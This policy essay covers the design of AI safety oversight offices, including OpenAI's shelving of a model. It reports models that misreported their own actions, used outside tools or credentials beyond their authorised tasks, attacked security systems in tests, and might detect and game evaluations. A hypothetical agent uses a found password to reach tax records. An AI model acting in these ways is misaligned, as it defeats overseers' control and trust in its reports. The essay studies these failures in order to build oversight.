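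Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 version, relied on committees and did not name one official with the power to block a release. It set critical capability levels, at which a model could do serious harm without extra protection. A model that reached one could go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had accepted the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk was under control. Google's internal safety councils could serve as this body. Under the framework, the company also aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious risk to the public that the company had not dealt with.

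All three companies thus wrote down who reviews a dangerous model and left the final decision to people who also want the company to succeed. Bank boards want their banks to succeed too, but supervisors can inspect a bank's records and punish it for ignoring its risk officer. Nobody outside an AI company has comparable authority over most of these policies.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

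OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, as part of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and the company confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what work it had done, according to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal could not identify (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). It sometimes misreported its own actions or tried to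 use outside tools when this could be unsafe, though it also gave up less easily on hard tasks. Researchers had flagged the behaviour during testing, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

The public accounts do not show who made the decision, and several explanations fit what OpenAI has published. Jain may have made it or only announced it. The advisory group may have recommended against release and Altman may have agreed, or the managers in charge of the model may have withdrawn it before anyone had to refuse. The board committee may have used its authority to delay a launch, or may only have been told of the decision.

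It is also unclear whether the Preparedness Framework applied. The framework mainly covers what a model can do and whether the safeguards match, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were in how it behaved. Capability and behaviour overlap, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had treated unauthorised actions by a model as one of two ways it could cause serious cyber harm. But Jain's "bar" could equally have been an ordinary product standard, because an assistant that misdescribes its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

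GPT-6.1 Astra may not be shelved permanently. In November OpenAI cited it as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, which suggests that the company could still release a corrected version.

OpenAI's earlier decision to release GPT-6 Astra is no easier to trace. The company announced on 1 September that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient, but it didn't name an official or committee. By contrast, when OIRA returned the ozone rule in 2011, it stated in its letter that the president had ordered the return. The public also gets less information about a refusal than about an approval, because OpenAI publishes its safety results when it launches a model, and it never launched the one it refused to release.

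The decision is still good evidence that safety tests can stop a planned release at a leading company, though it was not the hardest test of that. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month, and OpenAI had introduced two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Customers therefore had other new models to use. OpenAI was also under heavy pressure after the Hugging Face attack and several later incidents, and had just paused some of its training. Refusing to release the model would have been harder, and stronger evidence, if a rival had just released a better one and OpenAI had nothing else to sell.

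Another difficulty is that the company chooses the tests. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task in 56 per cent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Yet in the British institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets far more often than Sol. Both results can be correct, because a model may learn to avoid one kind of misconduct and not another. A safety officer who had seen only the company's test would have had little reason to object.

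### What the White House Accord asks of companies

The day after OpenAI confirmed its decision, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

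1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

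The fourth layer resembles the rule for banks because it gives the safety staff and auditors a way to reach the board. But the accord does not protect their pay or designate one officer who must report to the chief executive. Under the accord, the committee should see that problems are fixed, but it has no express power to stop a release in the meantime.

A committee's independence also depends on who can remove its members. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so if directors blocked one of its models, he could vote them out at the next election. A chief executive would find this harder at a company whose votes are spread among many shareholders.

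The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also lets companies choose their own auditor and method. A company that dislikes one evaluator's report can therefore hire another the next year. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set common standards and acknowledged that the accord's steps might one day become law. In talks with the Super Intelligence Force, they have since accepted dates for some of these steps.

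Supporters can argue that companies would have fought a law for years, while the accord got six of them to accept outside auditors in an afternoon. Public promises also give employees and journalists a standard to hold a company to. But the company that most needs a check is also the most likely to abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic's experience with its pause commitment suggests.

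### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

In November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked this work to the accord. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers. METR will study the monitoring and alignment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

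Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish information it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a sensible compromise, since readers can at least learn that something is missing.

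The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised. On 12 September Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's agreements instead give each evaluator the access its assessment needs. OpenAI could reply that this is only the first phase, and it has promised longer engagements later. The difference still matters because an evaluator with an employee's access can follow up a problem that nobody thought to include in the assessment.

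These evaluators can inform the public and the board, but they have no stated power to hold back a model. California sued OpenAI the same month. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and blamed a culture that he said put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI has yet to answer these claims at trial. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, including ones it would never choose to show an evaluator.

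## Designing an AI safety office: the choices and a worked charter

Anyone designing an office to oversee AI can borrow features from the offices described so far, although some of these features conflict. In the table, an asterisk marks a feature that occurred alongside the outcome in the last column but has not been shown to cause it. A dash means that public sources are inconclusive.

| Office | Access to the top | Override power | Legal basis | Tenure | Own technical staff | Outcome |
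|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of War Mobilization | Roosevelt's trust* | Directive* | Order, then statute | Two years from 1944 | No | Settled disputes for three years |
| Nixon's drug abuse office | Through one aide* | Budget review | Order, then statute with a sunset clause | No fixed term | Some | Early success, then decline; closed in 1975 |
| OIRA | Through the budget director | Clearance* | Order for its reviews | No fixed term | Analysts | Reviewing rules since 1981; long delays in 2012–2013 |
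| Naval Reactors | Right to see two secretaries* | Clearance* | Order that only a new law can end | Eight years* | Yes* | No reactor accident, by its own account |
| NASA's safety office, 1986–2003 | Reported to the Administrator | Little in practice* | Agency decision | No fixed term | Too few* | Largely silent during *Columbia*'s last flight |
| Singapore's corruption bureau | Prime minister, with the president as second route* | None, but it can arrest officials | Constitution and statute | President can refuse a removal* | Investigators | Has pursued ministers |
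| Risk officers at large US banks | Chief executive and board committee* | None required | Regulation | No fixed term | Varies | Better results in 2007–2008 under the board; no measured effect when the law required an officer |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | No stated right | None | Ministers' decision | No fixed term | Yes* | Finds faults but cannot delay a release |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Commission under Xi* | Clearance over public AI services | Party and state | — | — | Controls chatbots; softened its 2023 rules |
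| Super Intelligence Force | President and his chief of staff | None | President's announcement | At the president's pleasure | None announced | Too early to judge |

Naval Reactors and NASA's safety office are the most useful pair to compare. Both had access to top leadership, but only Naval Reactors had its own engineers and could hold up the work. Because Naval Reactors also worked under easier conditions, the comparison supports giving an office testers and the power to withhold clearance, but it doesn't prove that these measures prevent accidents.

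### A right of access or the leader's favour

A written right of access to the chief executive protects an office when its allies leave. Jerome Jaffe lost his access to Nixon when one aide moved on, and his office's statute gave him no other route. But a written right can't make a chief executive listen, and a director who insists on her meetings may lose the goodwill that makes them useful. Byrnes did well by relying on Roosevelt's trust. Still, a written right has little downside, and it matters most to a later director whom the chief executive hardly knows.

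The rules should also cover complaints about the office, because a private call can undo its work, as one from Sacks reportedly did in May 2026. A charter can require officials to complain in writing and give the director a day to answer, though it can't stop a president from taking private calls.

Access also depends on where the office sits. SCSP's *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, an early memo from an American think tank, compared three locations. A new agency would gather expertise and keep problems from being missed between departments, but it would be slow and costly to set up. An office inside an existing department could use that department's staff and powers, but might also adopt its outlook. An office beside the president would be neutral among the departments, but it could not regulate companies directly and would have little control over independent agencies.

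That hold is stronger now that the White House reviews those agencies' rules and the president can dismiss most of their heads. The office still could not regulate companies, so an office beside the president is better suited to controlling what departments do with AI than to licensing developers.

### Clearance, orders and budgets

Clearance works well for AI because deployment is a definite step that an office can hold up, and the department has to provide the evidence. The office itself should decide which updates are too minor to need approval, as OIRA does with regulations.

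Dealing with a system that is already running requires directive power, because clearance does not affect it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a bill by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order works quickly, but the official who gives it may not know which hospitals depend on the model. A short time limit on the order reduces the damage if it is a mistake.

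Budget review is the weakest of the three here, because a department can deploy a model for almost nothing. It still helps ensure that departments set aside money for testing.

### Silence, overruling and a second route

The charter should state what happens when the office misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the office has to work fast, but it will also approve files it has not read, and a department can exploit the rule by applying just before a holiday. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, the office can block a deployment without ever explaining why. A better rule keeps the deployment on hold and sends the case to the chief executive the next day, with the director's explanation for the delay. Because this takes up the chief executive's time, the director has a good reason to meet the deadline.

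The chief executive should be able to overrule the office, because he is responsible for the consequences of delay as well as the danger. However, he may also be the person in the greatest hurry. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposed a stricter arrangement for a possible US government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

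Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or forbid training runs at a new scale and some uses of finished models within the project. The president could order an immediate halt, but resuming would require a supermajority of the board. This makes sense if a mistaken halt would delay the project by days but a mistaken restart could be irreversible. However, unelected experts would then make one of the country's most important decisions.

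Under a milder rule, only the chief executive can overrule the office, and must do so in a signed statement that answers its reasons. When Michael Griffin launched *Discovery* in 2006 over two written objections, everyone could see who had decided and what he had known. The chief executive can still make a bad decision under this rule, but nobody can later claim that there was no warning.

The office also needs a second reporting route for when the chief executive has a personal stake or suppresses a finding. American departments have inspectors general, internal auditors who can demand records and hear whistleblowers. The law lets whistleblowers report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, though Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger is hard to establish when experts disagree about the risks. She suggests protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe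 that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Officials will confide less in a director who can go outside whenever she loses an argument. Singapore allows its second route only when the prime minister refuses, and a charter for an AI office should similarly list the situations in which the director may go outside.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and protected tenure

A statute can keep an office open when a president loses interest in it, but in the United States it can no longer do much to protect the director from being fired.

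In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the FTC. The law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he accused them of none of these. He told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone and that the officials who use it are the President's assistants. In his view, the President must be able to dismiss them, or voters could not hold the President responsible for what they do. Roberts considered the FTC executive because it writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court.

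According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), three justices dissented, objecting that the Constitution has no clause on dismissal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. They also asked why the Federal Reserve alone should be exempt. The Court had upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day, citing the bank's distinct history, which no AI office could claim.

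An office that could block a private company's model would almost certainly be executive by this test, so a president could dismiss its director for refusing to approve a model. Congress could still give her a fixed term, since the U.S. Supreme Court accepted terms that the president can cut short. A term sets the date for a new appointment, and Congress can give the Senate a vote on that appointment, but the term does not protect her from dismissal before then.

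Congress may still be able to limit the dismissal of some "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head. Earlier rulings allowed this, and the Court did not settle the question. Designers may therefore have to choose between access to the president and protection from dismissal, because he can probably remove a director who reports straight to him more easily than one who works for a cabinet secretary.

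The second route looks safer. The Court contrasted executive powers with powers to investigate and inform, which an earlier decision had treated as helping Congress. An auditor who can examine the evidence and report to Congress, but can't block anything, therefore has a better chance of keeping protected tenure.

Congress could also put a commission in charge and require a quorum or a supermajority vote. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. An AI commission with too few members to vote would block every model if models needed its approval, but none if they were approved by default.

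The argument for a sunset clause is stronger for an AI safety office than it was for Nixon's drug office, because a test written this year may be useless in two years. But if the whole office expires, the president at the time may not care to renew it. It is safer to keep the office and let only the technical thresholds expire every year.

Sunset clauses are also useful in rules that limit other people's powers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal that would override state AI laws for only three years. States could then regulate AI again if they were dissatisfied with federal oversight, though AI companies would have released many models by then.

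### Testers and promoters

An office without its own testers learns only what the department or the developer chose to measure. OpenAI's test and the British institute's test ranked the same two models in opposite orders. The objection to hiring testers is cost, because good ones are scarce and companies pay them well. SCSP suggested several ways to find staff. Permanent employees have fewer conflicts of interest but cost more. Fellows on loan from companies bring current knowledge, but a developer may not want to show its model to someone who will soon work for a competitor. A publicly funded research centre could supply lasting expertise with less of this conflict.

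Hastings-Woodhouse would create two teams, one to audit the project's safety methods and one only to estimate the danger of the next step. She worries that people who must decide whether to proceed will skew their estimates. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, also wanted to keep the estimate distinct from the decision, but it did not recommend separate staffs because the two staffs might stop talking to each other. A small office can get much of the benefit of separation by having its testers write down their estimate before the director hears why the department wants to move quickly.

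The testers also need a way to disagree with the director. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel of three, ideally with members from outside the employee's chain of command, considers an employee's technical objection. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a surrogate to argue the case for an employee who wants to stay anonymous.

Some governments also give the officials who oversee AI safety the job of promoting AI. The Super Intelligence Force has to protect the public and keep the American lead in AI. The Justice Department's task force recommends priorities for prosecutors, but it also advises on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Officials with both duties are less likely to overlook the benefits lost through delay. But a department that wants a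 model will argue for its benefits anyway, so the safety office can record those benefits in its decision and leave promotion to others.

### What AI changes

Most of the offices in the table dealt with government departments or with industries that change slowly. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, lists the usual criticisms of comparing AI to nuclear technology: AI is software with many uses, it develops unpredictably fast, private companies play a large part in it, and experts disagree about its dangers. She replies that a comparison can be valuable because it shows what will not transfer. For example, Naval Reactors can demand that every reactor respond slowly because it designs them all, while an AI office has to take models as companies build them.

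The American government has no general power to make companies wait for clearance, though it has improvised at least once with export controls. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of export control restrictions, which the government lifted on 30 June. Export rules are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are a poor substitute for a procedure in which someone examines a model and gives reasons.

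Several proposals would let the government block unsafe AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt dangerous deployments.

Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. for an order blocking the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Charlie Bullock of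 the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

A company can reasonably want judges to check officials, but it is also helping to write the rules for its own supervision. The draft gives the government an emergency power rather than a clearance process, because the government would have to show that disaster was close. A model that misbehaves in a few per cent of simulations would probably stay on the market.

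AI systems may change too often for the office to review every update. Suppose 20 departments each use 10 AI systems and the developers update each system monthly. The office would face 2,400 updates a year, or about ten every working day. It would have to focus on the changes that matter, such as a large gain in ability or permission to use another computer system.

Even before release, a model could try to escape its developer's computers, or a spy could steal it. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require approval before the main training, after it, before internal use, and before the model gets any new access. An office that checks only finished products would miss the first three stages.

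Finally, the results are uncertain. The designer of an American nuclear reactor has to show that a large meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an advanced AI model, which may even detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that developers may be able to train very advanced models before they can prove them safe, and that pauses are therefore likely. An office dealing with today's models can only measure particular failures and decide how much doubt to accept.

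### A model charter

The following charter is for an office that controls what government departments do with AI.

1. **Scope.** A department must apply before it deploys an AI system above a set level of ability or gives one important new permissions. Trials on live systems count as deployment. The office sets the levels, and they expire after 12 months.
2. **Access.** The director may see the chief executive within one working day. Anyone who appeals to him against the office must do so in writing, and the director has one day to reply.
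3. **Clearance.** The office approves, approves with conditions or refuses within ten working days, and gives its reasons.
4. **Emergencies.** The director may order a department to switch off a system for 72 hours. A longer stop needs the chief executive's agreement.
5. **Silence.** If the office misses a deadline, the system stays off and the case goes to the chief executive the next day.
6. **Overruling.** Only the chief executive may overrule the office, in a signed statement that answers its reasons. An independent auditor and a committee of the legislature receive it within seven days.
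7. **Second route.** The director may take the evidence to the auditor and the committee if the chief executive has a personal interest, fails to decide within five days or tells her to hide a finding.
8. **Testing.** The office has its own testers and budget. Departments must give it the model, the logs and all test results. The testers record their estimate before the director hears the department's case.
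9. **No promotion.** The office does not buy, fund or promote AI, but it records the cost of delay in every decision.
10. **Duration.** A statute creates the office. The director serves six years, and the chief executive must give the legislature his reasons if he dismisses her earlier. The legislature reviews the office every five years.

### Three breaches in 50 runs

Suppose a labour department wants an AI agent to process unemployment claims. The agent is allowed to read claims and draft decisions, but not to enter other agencies' systems. In 3 of 50 simulated runs, the agent found a password in a file and used it to log in to a copy of the tax agency's records.

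The observed rate is 3 ÷ 50, or 6 per cent. Fifty runs are too few to pin the rate down, so the office calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range from a method that catches the true rate about 95 times in 100. The simplest formula gives a lower limit below zero here, so it uses another, the Wilson interval. With *p* = 0.06, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, this is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) ≈ 0.02 to 0.16.

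The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16 per cent. The department expects 500 claims a day. If real claims resemble the simulated ones, the agent would break into the tax records about 30 times a day, or anywhere from about 10 to 80 times. Under the charter, the decision would go like this, in working days:

- **Day 1.** The department applies and hands over the model and its logs.
- **Day 2.** The testers notice that all three breaches began when the agent met a locked record. Only 12 of the 50 runs contained one, so the rate in those runs was 25 per cent.
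- **Days 3–5.** The testers run 100 new claims, each with a locked record, and the agent breaks out in 21. They write down a rate of 14 to 30 per cent for such claims.
- **Day 6.** The head of the department tells the director that 40,000 people are waiting for money. The director records this as the cost of delay.
- **Day 10.** The director refuses full deployment but lets the agent draft decisions on a computer with no outside connections. A clerk checks and sends each one. For full deployment, she requires 300 runs in a row with a locked record and no breach.
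- **Days 11–13.** The head of the department appeals in writing, the director replies, and the chief executive upholds the decision.
- **Day 25.** The developer delivers a corrected model.
- **Day 28.** The model has passed all 300 runs, and the director approves it on condition that the tax agency's system rejects the agent's logins.

The 3/*n* rule, already applied to the Navy's reactors, puts the highest plausible breakout rate after 300 clean runs at about 1 per cent. Fifty clean runs would have been weak evidence, because a half-repaired model that still broke out 2 per cent of the time would have about a 36 per cent chance of passing all 50. Its chance of passing all 300 would be only about 0.2 per cent.

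Even a 1 per cent rate could mean about one breach a day, since roughly 120 of the 500 daily claims would contain a locked record, so the director also wants the tax agency to reject the logins. That protection would work even if the model had detected the test and changed its behaviour.

### The same case with a weaker office or an eager chief executive

Suppose the director has access but no clearance power. The department tells her about the agent on day 1 as a courtesy and plans to start it on day 3. She reads the summary and asks for a delay, but the department head replies that 47 of the 50 runs went perfectly. The director sees the chief executive on day 2. He asks each side for a page, leaves for a summit, and backs her on day 10.

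By the end of that day the agent has worked for eight days and has probably broken into the tax records about 240 times. If the chief executive had decided at their first meeting, the result would have been the same as with clearance. The director's case was also weaker, because nobody had to give her the model and she never learned about the locked records.

In another version, the office has its full charter, but the chief executive has promised voters to clear the backlog by the end of the month. On day 13 he overrules the refusal, which requires him to sign a statement explaining why he accepts a model that broke out in 21 of 100 runs with a locked record. Some leaders would hesitate and accept the restricted version rather than sign.

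If he signs, the agent starts the next day. After the first real breach, the director can switch it off for 72 hours, but he can switch it back on. By then the auditor and the committee either have his statement or will receive it within days. If his family owned shares in the developer, the director could have taken the evidence to the auditor and the committee as soon as she knew.

He could also dismiss her, as an American president lawfully could. Her replacement could approve the model but would have to give reasons, and the testers' estimate would remain on file. The charter therefore can only make a determined chief executive act openly, not stop him, and the legislature would then have to decide whether to respond.

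### Delay, concentrated power and lobbying

The fictional office delayed full deployment for more than five weeks while people waited for money. If the danger had not been real, the delay would have done only harm. Most of the harm from excessive caution is never reported. Restricted approval reduces the harm from the delay because clerks can use the drafts from day 10.

A deadline alone would not prevent delays, as OIRA's backlog in 2012 and 2013 showed. Sending late cases to the chief executive helps when the office is slow, but not when he wants the delay. An office that reports to the top will always be open to that abuse, so the auditor should publish how long each decision took.

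The concern about concentrated power is more serious. A leader could use a clearance office to punish a company he dislikes or to keep the best models for his own purposes. According to CNA, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in 2026 and later forced it to suspend its most advanced models. Whatever the reasons for those actions, a company that has quarrelled with the government will suspect retaliation when an official blocks its product.

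The charter gives the office no power to choose suppliers or decide what a model is for. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly confines her board to technical safety, though she admits that fear of a rival country can still affect how much risk the board's members accept. If Congress extends clearance to private companies, a developer should be able to challenge a refusal quickly in court. Anthropic's draft is right to involve a judge, but officials should be able to hold a model for a few days while the judge reads the evidence.

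A single office gives companies one target to lobby, and its staff will depend on those companies for knowledge. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that Jay Clayton has pointed to finance as an example, because regulators there worked out their risk models with the industry. Working this closely teaches officials a great deal, but it also gives companies many chances to persuade them.

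If the power were spread among several departments, companies would still have a central target, because they would lobby the president. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, and ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, advises Trump on AI. An office can at least publish a list of its meetings, as OIRA does, and its testers can finish their estimate before any lobbyist reaches the director.

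Congress should also avoid making the office the only body that can stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, if a developer persuaded the Commerce Department not to go to court, no other federal agency could act against it.
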